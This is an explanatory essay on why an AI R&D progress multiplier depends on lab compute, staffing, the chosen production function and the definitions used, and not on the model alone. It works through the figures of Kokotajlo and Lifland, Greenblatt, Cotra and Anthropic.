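# Why an AI research progress multiplier is not a fixed property of a model

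## What is a progress multiplier, and what does its definition hold fixed?

An AI R&D progress multiplier, or progress multiplier, is how many times faster AI research advances with help from AI systems than without it. At a multiplier of 1 the help makes no difference, and at 3 a lab does three months' worth of research in one month. Forecasters use the multiplier to estimate how soon AI might speed up its own development. The AI company Anthropic watches a related threshold, a doubling of its overall pace of progress, which Kwa (2026) describes in a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

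Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) defined the term in detail in *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the background research for AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop over the following few years. People often quote a multiplier as a property of a particular AI model, like its size, but whether it is one depends on what happens inside a lab and on what the definition holds constant.

### How a lab makes AI progress

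Research at an AI company runs in a loop. Researchers think of ideas for better algorithms or training data, pick some to test, write the code, run experiments on the company's chips and interpret the results. Whatever works goes into the next large training run, which produces the model the company will use or sell. Kokotajlo and Lifland sort this work into experiment selection (having ideas, ranking them, interpreting results) and experiment implementation (coding, running and monitoring). They expect AI to take over implementation first, because code is easier to check than a choice of experiment. People in the field usually call skill at experiment selection "research taste".

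In the typical month they describe, several teams share the chips that the big training run doesn't use. Each team does one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to catch bugs. If an idea works at the smallest scale, the team tests it at larger and larger scales until it is ready for the big run. The chips are rarely idle, because while one team writes code, other teams run experiments. So if everyone coded ten times faster, the lab would not have enough chips to run ten times as many experiments.

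This process uses computing power, or compute, in several ways. Training compute goes into the models that a lab will use or release. Experiment compute goes into testing ideas. Inference compute runs copies of an existing model, including copies that work as research assistants. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), most writers who say just "compute" mean training compute, because more of it yields more capable models. Others mean experiment compute, because a shortage of it could hold up research however much labour there is.

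Outsiders know little about how labs divide their chips. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's typical month, the big training run uses most of them, but evidence from a real lab suggests that most go to experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% into experiments, counting as an experiment any training that did not directly shape a public product. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* also puts most of that compute in research and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on inference compute's share of research spending, though OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, another supplement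 to AI 2027, projected that a leading company in 2027 would use 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers, 35% for their experiments, 20% to generate training data, and the rest for training runs and customers.

The loop produces algorithmic progress, an improvement in how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In 2026, a lab needs about one seven-hundredth of the compute it needed in 2019 to match the language model GPT-2 at predicting text. Overall AI progress also includes gains from training models with more compute, but the progress multiplier covers only algorithmic progress.

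### Weeks without AI per week with it

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the progress multiplier as the number of weeks the leading AI project would need, without using AI to speed up the work, to make as much algorithmic progress as it makes in one week with AI. If five weeks without AI match one week with it, the multiplier is 5. The comparison assumes that the project with AI uses it as it normally would, and that the project doesn't significantly scale up its compute in either case.

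The question refers to "post-2024 AIs", which leaves it slightly unclear whether the unaided project may keep the coding assistants of 2024. The multiplier accounts for compute bottlenecks but not for research getting harder as the easy ideas run out. A lab that works five times faster uses up its easy ideas in a fifth of the time, but its multiplier stays at 5.

An appendix adds clarifications that Kokotajlo and Lifland admit "seem inelegant". Each one settles something that nobody could settle by examining the model.

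One of them concerns which uses of AI the unaided project may keep, since an AI project needs AI models to work on. Kokotajlo and Lifland let models play a "static role", which means that a model can be the subject of an experiment or a fixed part of a training process. For instance, it can generate synthetic data or serve as the source for distillation, in which a lab trains one model on another's outputs. It cannot help improve the training process or propose, rank or implement experiments. This is meant to count only gains in the kind of work that human researchers do now. If the definition instead treated synthetic data as forbidden help, the unaided project would be slower and the multiplier higher, with exactly the same model.

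The unaided case also assumes a hypothetical human workforce. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the staff the project would have had if hiring had continued on its historical trend and nobody had automated anything, with time for new recruits to settle in. They warn that the result is therefore not a multiplier on the human labour a lab has at the time. If a lab stopped hiring because AI agents did the work, they would still compare its progress with that of the larger staff it would otherwise have had.

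The definition also holds staff and compute fixed across companies. AI 2027 follows a fictional leading company called OpenBrain, and the appendix uses OpenBrain's projected researchers and compute for every company. A rival's multiplier is therefore calculated as if OpenBrain's staff and chips were combined with the rival's latest AI systems. According to a footnote, once AI does most of the research, the unaided pace depends heavily on the number and quality of the human researchers, so a company's multiplier would rise sharply if it dismissed its obsolete employees. New chips would also raise it, since AIs can make better use of large amounts of compute than humans can. Kokotajlo and Lifland call their fix the "least bad solution" they have found, and they concede that it makes the number less relevant to any actual lab. This drawback matters most when comparing labs.

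The ban on scaling up compute has a small exception for trying out improved algorithms. A project may increase its compute by perhaps 1%, and its largest training run by at most 1% in total. Without a cap like this, a lab could train a bigger model and count the gain as research speed.

The last clarification is the hardest to apply. AI with different strengths may lead a lab to work on different problems. Cheap, fast coding, for example, favours projects that need a lot of code and few chips. A week spent on those projects may produce quite different things from a week spent on the ones humans would have chosen. Kokotajlo and Lifland tell the reader to reduce the difference to a single dimension "for simplicity", but they don't say how to weigh one kind of output against the other. Whoever estimates the multiplier has to choose a weighting, and the model does not determine that choice.

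### The multiplier as a ratio

In symbols, the definition comes to this:

$$M = \frac{F(L_{\text{AI}},\, E)}{F(L_0,\, E)}$$

$M$ is the multiplier and $E$ is experiment compute. $L_{\text{AI}}$ is effective research labour with AI, which combines human and AI work into one quantity, adjusted for speed, amount and quality. $L_0$ is the same quantity without AI. $F$ is a production function, which gives research output (here, the pace of algorithmic progress) from its inputs.

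The model's abilities enter only through $L_{\text{AI}}$, the amount of AI labour. That amount also depends on how many copies run and how fast, and so on how much inference compute the lab sets aside for them. It depends too on the tools, permissions, review steps and working habits through which the lab uses the model. The budget for experiments sets $E$. The research agenda shapes $F$, because some problems need more compute per idea than others. The denominator is the baseline, the pace the lab would have managed without AI, which nobody observes once everyone has AI. Using the same $E$ in the numerator and denominator is a simplification, because a chip running a copy of the model cannot run an experiment at the same time.

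Kwa uses a ratio of the same form for something narrower, a researcher's output after AI divided by their output before it. This ratio leaves out compute and is close to serial labour acceleration, the factor by which staff would have to speed up without AI to match what they achieve with it.

### Elasticity, Cobb-Douglas and CES

The multiplier from extra labour depends on how strongly research progress responds to labour. Economists express this as an elasticity, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If the elasticity of progress to labour is 0.5, 1% more labour makes progress about 0.5% faster. If the elasticity is constant, it also serves as an exponent for larger changes, so four times the labour multiplies the pace of progress by $4^{0.5}$, or 2.

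The simplest production function with constant elasticities is Cobb-Douglas, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. Kwa illustrates it with a researcher who spends half the working week on code. If AI raises the output of code eightfold and changes nothing else, the researcher's total output rises by a factor of $8^{0.5}$, about 2.83. For a whole lab, the function could be $F = L^{a}E^{1-a}$, where $L$ is labour, $E$ is experiment compute and $a$ is the elasticity of progress to labour. Experiment compute then cancels out of the ratio of progress with AI to progress without it, and the multiplier is $(L_{\text{AI}}/L_0)^{a}$.

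Holding OpenBrain's workforce fixed prevents the multiplier from changing just because the number of researchers changes. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and its AI does the work of 24,000 more. With $a = 0.5$, the multiplier is the square root of 25,000/1,000, which is 5. If the lab dismisses 500 people, the ratio becomes 24,500/500, or 49, and the multiplier rises to 7, even though the AI is the same and research has slowed by about 1%.

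Cobb-Douglas has one implausible feature. It lets unlimited labour produce unlimited progress from a fixed stock of chips. The CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") drops that assumption:

$$F = \left[\alpha L^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)E^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the weight of labour, and $\rho$ sets how well one input can replace the other. Kwa compares inputs that can replace each other to butter and margarine, and inputs that can't to left and right shoes. At $\rho = 1$ the inputs are perfect substitutes, and as $\rho$ approaches 0 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When $\rho$ is below 0, the scarcer input caps output. The online essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates the caps for equal weights and equal starting amounts. With unlimited labour and fixed compute, progress could become at most 4 times faster at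 $\rho = -0.5$, 32 times faster at $-0.2$ and 1,024 times faster at $-0.1$.

With $\rho = -0.5$ and the same starting point, the 25-fold increase in labour that gave a multiplier of 5 under Cobb-Douglas gives only 2.8. Quadrupling experiment compute in both the numerator and the denominator raises the multiplier to 4.6, with the same model and staff. Under CES with a negative $\rho$, compute no longer cancels out, so the definition has to specify a level of compute as well as hold it constant.

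The caps also depend on how scarce labour and compute are to begin with, so anyone who quotes a cap has to state that starting point. In a reply beneath the essay, a commenter imagines a world with today's chips and a single AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times slower than a typical employee. If a cap of around 4 followed from $\rho$ alone, billions of superintelligent machines could make research in Bob's world only four times faster. But actual labs already work far more than four times faster than Bob would.

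It also hasn't been established which function describes AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution, $1/(1-\rho)$, which is 1 for Cobb-Douglas and 0 when neither input can replace the other. The estimate is 2.58 when the second input is research compute, which would make labour and compute easy substitutes. It is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0, when the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments. The estimates differ because near-frontier experiments grow along with the largest models, so their price has risen faster than wages, and the same fall in labour's share of spending then supports the opposite conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. Even a full account of what a model can do would therefore not determine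 its multiplier.

### Why people attach one number to a model

Much of the habit can be traced to a table. Kokotajlo and Lifland set out a series of milestones and put one multiplier beside each:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the company's best coder | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the work of the best human AI researcher | 25 |
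| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research at a level far beyond the best human | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than the best human | 2,000 |

The full definitions of the milestones in the rows describe something closer to a workforce than a kind of model. An AI system counts as a superhuman coder only if the company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers. Those agents must, on average, finish coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time that the company's top coder would take. The superhuman AI researcher has to meet the same requirements for number and speed. At a company with 1,000 researchers, that means 30,000 agents. The same model could meet the requirements there and fail them at a company with as many researchers but a tenth of the chips. As with the multiplier, Kokotajlo and Lifland count the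 researchers that a company would have had without automation, so that layoffs cannot change which milestone it has reached.

So by the time the number 5 appears in the table, the copies, their speed and the compute they run on are already part of the label. The reasoning behind the 5 adds assumptions about the lab. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that superhuman coders make the writing of code about 100 times faster. Most of that gain disappears, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to discuss what they mean. What remains comes from changes in how the lab works:

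- It could give most of its chips to the most urgent project for a while (1.5 to 3 times faster).
- It could run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times).
- It could waste less compute on bugs and idle runs (1.2 to 2 times).
- It could design richer experiments (1.1 to 1.5 times).

They make a small reduction because thousands of copies of one model might share its blind spots. The product is 5.8, which they round down to 5 after considering what the calculation omits, and they describe the result as "just a guess". A lab that had the same coders but kept its old habits would not get most of those gains.

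The *AI 2027* scenario itself (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) drops these conditions. In it, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster with a model called Agent-1, a multiplier of 1.5. If China stole the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, it could raise its own research speed by "nearly 50%". The scenario therefore carries the multiplier over to China almost unchanged, even though China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, much of it on older chips that are harder to work with.

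On 31 December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland replaced this forecast with a new model of AI timelines that treats experiment compute as a separate input. A 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, relies most on estimates of coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers at AI companies. The update's first big milestone, the Automated Coder, is also defined in terms of a company and its staff. It is an AI for which the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

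## Which thing is being sped up: tasks, researchers, algorithms or overall AI progress?

Coding uplift measures the speed-up on one kind of task, while the progress multiplier measures the speed-up in AI progress as a whole. An engineer who writes code eight times faster isn't eight times as productive, and a lab full of such engineers doesn't improve its algorithms eight times as fast. Because the speed-up tends to shrink over the several steps from a single task to overall progress, anyone who quotes a figure has to decide at which step to measure it.

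Kwa's researcher spends half the week on code and produces eight times as much of it with AI. Suppose the week has 40 hours and the researcher still splits it evenly between code and everything else. The 20 hours of coding now produce what used to take 160, while the other 20 hours produce the same as before. All of that would take 180 hours without AI, so the researcher gets through this week's work 4.5 times as fast. But without AI nobody would have spent 160 hours on that code, because much of it isn't worth so much effort. Under Kwa's formula, which accounts for this, the new week is worth 2.83 old ones. If everyone at the lab gains as much, algorithms improve about 1.8 times as fast and AI overall about 1.5 times as fast, using a conversion explained below.

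So one lab, using one model in one week, has five correct multipliers: 8, 4.5, 2.8, 1.8 and 1.5. Only 1.8, the multiplier for algorithms, is a progress multiplier.

### Four notions of uplift

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, separated four things that people might mean by "productivity uplift" in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026). Three of them are thought experiments about a company that loses its AI, and the fourth is a share:

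- Serial labour acceleration, the notion behind Kwa's estimate: to get as much done as it does now without AI (or with only the AI of 2020), the company would need everyone to work X times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking.
- Parallel labour acceleration: the company would instead need X times as many people. The newcomers have the same mix of skills as the current staff and know the company equally well.
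- Current work acceleration: the company repeats last week's work without AI, and X is how many times longer the work takes.
- Fraction of work done by AIs: the share of the work that AI does, counted in lines of code or in some other way.

The same number means something different on each of these scales. A company whose staff all work ten times faster is better off than one with ten times the staff, because extra people have to divide up the work, keep each other informed and wait for each other's results. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares tenfold serial acceleration to a "time warp bubble" in which a researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research that much. If that is right, a large serial acceleration may have no parallel equivalent.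 A smaller one can be converted into a parallel equivalent, given an assumption about how well extra people substitute for speed. If doubling the staff were worth as much as making everyone 1.5 times faster, the lab in the example would need almost six times its staff to match a serial acceleration of 2.8.

Current work acceleration is usually higher than serial labour acceleration, because people take on different work once AI makes it quick. Kwa describes colleagues at METR who have AI write things they would never write by hand, such as a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks. If the diagram would take 25 hours by hand and takes one hour with AI, the speed-up on that task is 25, but the diagram may be worth barely more than one hour of work. Measuring only last year's work understates the speed-up. The example researcher's old 40-hour week would take 22.5 hours with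 AI, a speed-up of less than two, but this ignores the benefit of the extra code. The 2.8 lies between the two measures because it is based on the value of the new work instead of the hours it would take.

This kind of change in what people work on is common. In an earlier survey of its engineers and researchers, Anthropic found that 27% of the work they did with Claude consisted of tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls both current work acceleration and the fraction of work done by AIs "relatively useless" for this reason.

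The fraction of work done by AI is the hardest of the four to turn into a speed-up. In the example, suppose AI writes all the code. Code now accounts for 160 of the 180 hours' worth of work, so AI does 89% of the total. Having only a ninth of the work left doesn't make the researcher nine times faster, because they still spend half the week telling the AI what to write and checking the result. Greenblatt points out that it's unclear how to count the time people spend learning enough about a task to hand it over. Respondents to Anthropic's earlier survey used Claude in 60% of their work and reported a 50% productivity gain, a multiplier of 1.5.

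Surveys can also ask about value directly. METR (2026) asked engineers and researchers how much AI had changed the value of their work. They put the multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. People who answer carefully should give little weight to AI-assisted work that nobody needed, such as an unnecessary diagram. METR has tentative reasons to think the answers are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest ones, and it suspects they had in mind its past findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Even an accurate answer would describe only one person's work. If most employees work four times faster but all depend on one step that hasn't sped up, the company gains much less than fourfold.

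### From researchers to algorithms to overall progress

To get from researchers to algorithms, Greenblatt starts with a simple case. If all the staff worked X times faster and experiment compute also grew X-fold, research would go X times faster. (He is talking about the pace at one moment, before diminishing returns set in, and he ignores the small disadvantage of having more chips instead of faster ones.) In a Cobb-Douglas function, this means that the exponents on labour and compute must add up to 1. Greenblatt's best guess is 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute:

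$$A = S^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

$A$ is how many times faster algorithms improve, $S$ is how many times faster serial labour becomes, and $C$ is the factor by which experiment compute grows. With no extra compute, $C$ is 1, so speeding up serial labour fourfold makes algorithmic progress $4^{0.55}$, or about 2.15, times faster. Greenblatt thinks the formula is roughly right for increases of less than thirtyfold.

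The next step is from algorithms to overall progress. Greenblatt's calculation assumes that faster researchers don't change how quickly training compute grows. He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. The two contributions add up, as an example with doublings shows. Researchers often measure overall progress by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose effective compute normally doubles three times a year, twice because of better algorithms and once because of larger runs. If algorithms improve 2.15 times as fast, they contribute 4.3 doublings instead of 2, and the total is 5.3 instead of 3. In general, if $P$ is the speed-up in overall progress,

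$$P = \tfrac{2}{3}A + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

For fourfold serial acceleration this gives 1.77, which Greenblatt rounds to 1.75.

He is unsure of the exponents, and considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labour "somewhat plausible". Those values change the result a great deal:

| Labour exponent | Algorithmic progress at fourfold serial acceleration | Overall progress at fourfold serial acceleration | Serial acceleration needed to double overall progress |
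|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 2.15 | 1.75 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

A lab whose staff worked four times faster would already have passed Anthropic's threshold of a doubling if the exponent were 0.7, but would be far below it if the exponent were 0.3. The model and the staff are the same in every row. Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict, so they don't show which row is right.

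The two-thirds share is also an assumption. If algorithms accounted for only half of overall progress, a fourfold serial acceleration would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 1.75, and doubling the overall pace would require a serial acceleration of 7.4 times instead of 5.3.

### Working backwards from a doubling

In November 2026 Cotra worked backwards from METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as in the year before. She calculated how much AI must be speeding up the researchers if AI was the cause.

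Larger training runs supply part of the progress, so algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The lower figure is right if algorithms provide two thirds of progress, as Greenblatt assumes, and the higher one if they provide half. Because she is unsure of the size of the speed-up and how much of it AI caused, she widens the range to 2 to 3. She then assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5, so she squares the range and finds that researchers must be working 4 to 9 times faster.

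The bottom of that range corresponds to a somewhat smaller speed-up. If algorithms improve exactly twice as fast and account for two thirds of progress, overall progress is only 1.67 times as fast.

Errors in the exponent matter more when working back from overall progress to researcher uplift. Greenblatt's lowest and highest exponents give results between 1.3 and 2.1 when he starts from fourfold serial acceleration, but between 3.7 and 21 when the starting point is a doubling of overall progress. Even the small change from Cotra's exponent of 0.5 to Greenblatt's 0.55 lowers her range from 4–9 to about 3.5–7.4. A fairly precise measurement of a lab's progress can therefore leave the uplift to its researchers very uncertain.

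Cotra's guess is about 10, a little above the range, because new ideas take more work to find after months of faster progress. She notes that this agrees surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12. This is good evidence for her guess only if the staff were estimating serial labour acceleration. An earlier figure from Anthropic staff shows how much it can matter which kind of speedup they meant.

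### What did "4x" mean at Anthropic?

In April 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It had asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them, compared with having no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean (an average that limits the influence of a few very high answers) of around 4. Anthropic wrote that it took this figure seriously and that it matched the company's own experience. But it put its "overall progress multiplier" below 2, and estimated that doubling progress this way would require uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than the survey showed, or about 40.

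Anthropic gave two reasons for the difference. One was that testing promising ideas at scale requires compute. The other came from following up early reports that the model had made major research contributions. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had competently carried out a plan that a person had specified, and this was mistaken for a discovery.

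In a separate survey in the same document, one of 18 people thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. That result concerns substitution and is of little use for estimating speed. The fourfold figure reappeared in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI. "Output" could mean the amount of work or its value.

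Greenblatt objected that nobody outside the company could tell what the 4 measured, though Anthropic later released more information about the survey. If the 4 meant serial labour acceleration, he wrote, overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, close to the company's threshold. He would then expect an Automated Coder in about 1.3 years instead of 4 years. But he thought that very unlikely. His own guess for serial labour acceleration was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. By his formula, 1.55 makes algorithmic progress about 1.27 times as fast and overall progress about 1.18 times as fast.

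Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) reached nearly the same result, converting a 1.6-fold increase in labour productivity into overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Todd adds that the AI Futures team gave him a similar estimate for labour. He distrusts the figure of 4 partly because of an earlier METR study in which, as Kwa recounts, software engineers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They were using the AI of early 2025, so the study is better evidence that people misjudge their gains than of how large the gains were a year later.

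Anthropic's explanation suggests that the survey didn't measure serial labour acceleration. The company warned that productivity uplift "on individual tasks" does not translate directly into faster research. A figure for individual tasks is closer to current work acceleration. In the example at the start of this section, a current work acceleration of 4.5 corresponded to a serial acceleration of 2.8.

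The larger disagreement is over how much uplift would double overall progress. Greenblatt estimates that this would take a serial labour acceleration of about 5, and he understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply about 8. The gap comes from different models of research, though Greenblatt describes his calculation as a simplified version of the AI Futures model with somewhat different constants. Small changes are enough to account for the gap, since his formula also gives 8 if the labour exponent falls from 0.55 to 0.44, or if algorithms supply slightly less than half of overall progress.

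Anthropic's figure of 40 could come from a different model of research, from undefined terms, or from both. If it refers to serial acceleration, it would require a labour exponent of about 0.25 in Greenblatt's formula, below the lowest value he finds plausible. A compute bottleneck would raise the amount of labour required, but even a fairly severe one, modelled by a CES function with $\rho = -0.5$, equal weights and equal starting amounts, requires only about 14 times the labour to double overall progress. Anthropic may have good reasons for a more pessimistic model, but the system card doesn't give the elasticity behind the estimate. Greenblatt asked the company to publish its reasoning or let outsiders review it privately.

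Undefined terms could also explain the whole difference between 5 and 40. Suppose Greenblatt is right that staff who reported a 4 had a true serial acceleration of 1.55. If they exaggerated larger gains in the same proportion, an answer of 40 would mean a true acceleration of about 15. If they exaggerated larger gains more, it might mean 5, and Anthropic and Greenblatt would agree. Greenblatt allows for this, saying his objection doesn't apply if Anthropic only meant that progress might double by the time a vague survey question gets an average answer of 40.

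"Progress" is also ambiguous. Anthropic's system card describes the threshold both as doubling the pace of "AI progress" and as fitting two years of "AI R&D progress" into one. Greenblatt treats these as different quantities. With his constants, doubling AI progress takes a serial acceleration of 5.3, but doubling AI R&D progress takes only about 3.5, the figure Kwa uses. This ambiguity can't explain why Anthropic's number is so high, because the gap is wider if the threshold refers to AI R&D progress.

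Anthropic's next assessment, in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, was also hard to convert. Anthropic wrote that AI's contribution was still "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace, and that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. The internal measures behind this statement combine productivity estimates with indicators of how much research AI assists, so they mix a speed-up with a share of work. The company has published only some of these measures, citing competition.

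A month later Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code output that its researchers were probably more than twice as productive, and suggested that he and the company were estimating different quantities. Both estimates can be right, because a lab's researchers can be more than twice as productive while its progress is less than twice as fast.

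## How does the multiplier change with the number and speed of copies?

A lab can run many thousands of copies of one model to do research. The number of copies and their speed depend on the lab's chips and how efficiently it uses them.

### From chips to researchers

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a lab gives $C$ chips to its AI researchers, each chip produces $q$ tokens per second, and each copy works at $v$ tokens per second. The number of copies is then

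$$N = \frac{C \times q}{v}$$

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the leading company in 2027 to have as much computing power as 10 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit of compute. If the company uses 5% of that, the equivalent of 500,000 chips, for AI researchers, they think it could run about 200,000 copies at roughly 400 tokens per second each. That is 80 million tokens per second in total, or 160 per chip. A rival with a tenth of the compute that used the same share for AI researchers could run only 20,000 copies of the same model at that speed.

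If a chip cost $2 an hour, the company would spend $1 million an hour to generate 288 billion tokens, or about $3.50 per million tokens. Anything that lowers the cost per token lets the company run more copies for the same money. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* models the number of copies as inference compute times algorithm quality, divided by a compute requirement per copy, so doubling algorithm quality has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

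An AI's research speed depends on how many tokens it needs to finish a task as well as how many it produces per second. At the same token rate, a model that needs half as many tokens finishes the task twice as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore define speed by how long tasks take. They treat the 200,000 copies as equivalent to 50,000 agents that each finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best humans. Neither the ratio of four copies to an agent nor the 30-fold speed follows from the token rate alone. At 30 agents per human researcher, 50,000 agents would suit a company with about 1,700 researchers.

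A lab can also run fewer copies at a higher speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that the company might have a few specialised chips that run a smaller number of copies at up to 2,000 tokens per second. If all its chips could reach that speed at the same cost per token, its 80 million tokens per second would support 40,000 of these copies instead of 200,000 slower ones.

### Why faster copies are worth more than extra ones

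One worker who is 30 times faster can do anything 30 ordinary workers can by doing their jobs one after another, but the reverse isn't always true, because some jobs can't start until others have finished. In a report for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of extra engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test each improvement, probably over several rounds. AI research has the same problem when the result of one experiment determines which experiment to run next.

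Extra researchers also repeat each other's work. A second team that discovers the same algorithm as the first adds almost nothing, whereas a second robot factory doubles the number of robots produced. Teams can avoid this duplication by coordinating, but that takes effort too.

Copies of one model are especially likely to repeat each other, because they have the same strengths and blind spots. Trammell suggests that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, a hundred of them might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein working with Niels Bohr.

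There are already signs that running another copy of today's agents adds less than running the first. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height, including some that people had missed. A second robot of the same height finds little left to pick. According to *Does AI speed up research?*, agents in March 2026 could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of an expert's work, but running an agent twice didn't produce two weeks' worth.

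Economists usually represent all these losses with a single exponent, which can be written $\lambda$. If AI makes the workforce $s$ times faster and $n$ times larger, the equivalent serial labour acceleration is

$$S = s \times n^{\lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 1$, extra workers help as much as extra speed, and at $\lambda = 0$ they don't help at all. Greenblatt has used 0.4 as an example and says it is around the harshest value he has seen. At 0.4, 30 times the workers count as only about 3.9 times the speed. In the last section's example, doubling the staff was worth making everyone 1.5 times faster. That corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.58, at which 30 times the workers count as about 7.3 times the speed.

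With an exponent of 0.4, a lab makes faster progress by running fewer, faster copies. Replacing 200,000 copies with 40,000 that are five times as fast multiplies serial labour by about 2.6. Under Greenblatt's formula, the lab's algorithms would then improve 1.7 times as fast, even though the model and the number of tokens it produces stay the same.

Published values of $\lambda$ are hard to compare because writers define it differently. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.4 converts extra workers into extra speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an exponent of 0.75 to convert the number of researchers directly into the pace of technological progress. Multiplying Greenblatt's 0.4 by his labour exponent of 0.55 gives 0.22, which is comparable to the 0.75. Thirty times the researchers would make progress about 13 times as fast with an exponent of 0.75, but about twice as fast with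 0.22.

### How AI 2027 arrives at 25

The multiplier of 25 that Kokotajlo and Lifland give for a superhuman AI researcher shows how much can depend on numbers and speed. They start with an imaginary company in which a digital copy replaces each employee and works 30 times as fast, and then they change one thing at a time:

| Step | Effect on algorithmic progress | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 | Informal poll, adjusted by judgement |
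| There are 30 times as many workers | 3 (90% interval 1.5 to 6) | Brainstorming |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 (1.25 to 5) | Survey of eight people, adjusted by judgement |
| The workers are less diverse | 0.25 to 0.95 | Guess |
| All of these together | 26 (8 to 139) | Simulation |

The first step gives 7 instead of 30 because the company has no more chips than before. Someone who works 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of work they experience. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this cut would reduce the pace of research per hour worked to about 22% of normal, and 22% of 30 is roughly 7. They extrapolated the 22% from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer they lowered because work at leading labs needs more compute.

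Some of the 30-fold increase in researchers goes into getting more from those scarce chips. Extra researchers can watch experiments as they run and stop them once the chips have a better use. They can check designs more carefully, think longer about results, and work on theory and other topics that need few experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland judge all this to be worth a factor of 3, which implies a parallelisation exponent of about 0.59 under Greenblatt's formula. Their interval of 1.5 to 6 corresponds to exponents from 0.22 to 0.96, which covers most of the possible range.

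To estimate the effect of quality, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best person instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. Since real companies already employ some of their best people, they counted only half of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which is a speedup of 2.5 times.

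The loss of diversity is the least certain step. They "wildly guess" that it multiplies the pace of research by between 0.28 and 0.95 (their table gives the low end as 0.25). A middle value of about 0.5 cancels most of the gain from having only top researchers. Without the extra speed and numbers, the calculation would give a multiplier of about 1.2, so nearly all of the 26 comes from the number and speed of the company's agents.

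Two other methods gave 417 and 24. The 417 came from multiplying separate guesses about better prioritisation, smaller experiments, better judgement and other factors. Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected it as too high. The 24 came from an earlier survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. It asked how fast progress would be with 30 copies of each employee, working 30 times as fast. The answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20, with a typical value of 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to convert overall progress into algorithmic progress, then multiplied it by 2.5 for quality.

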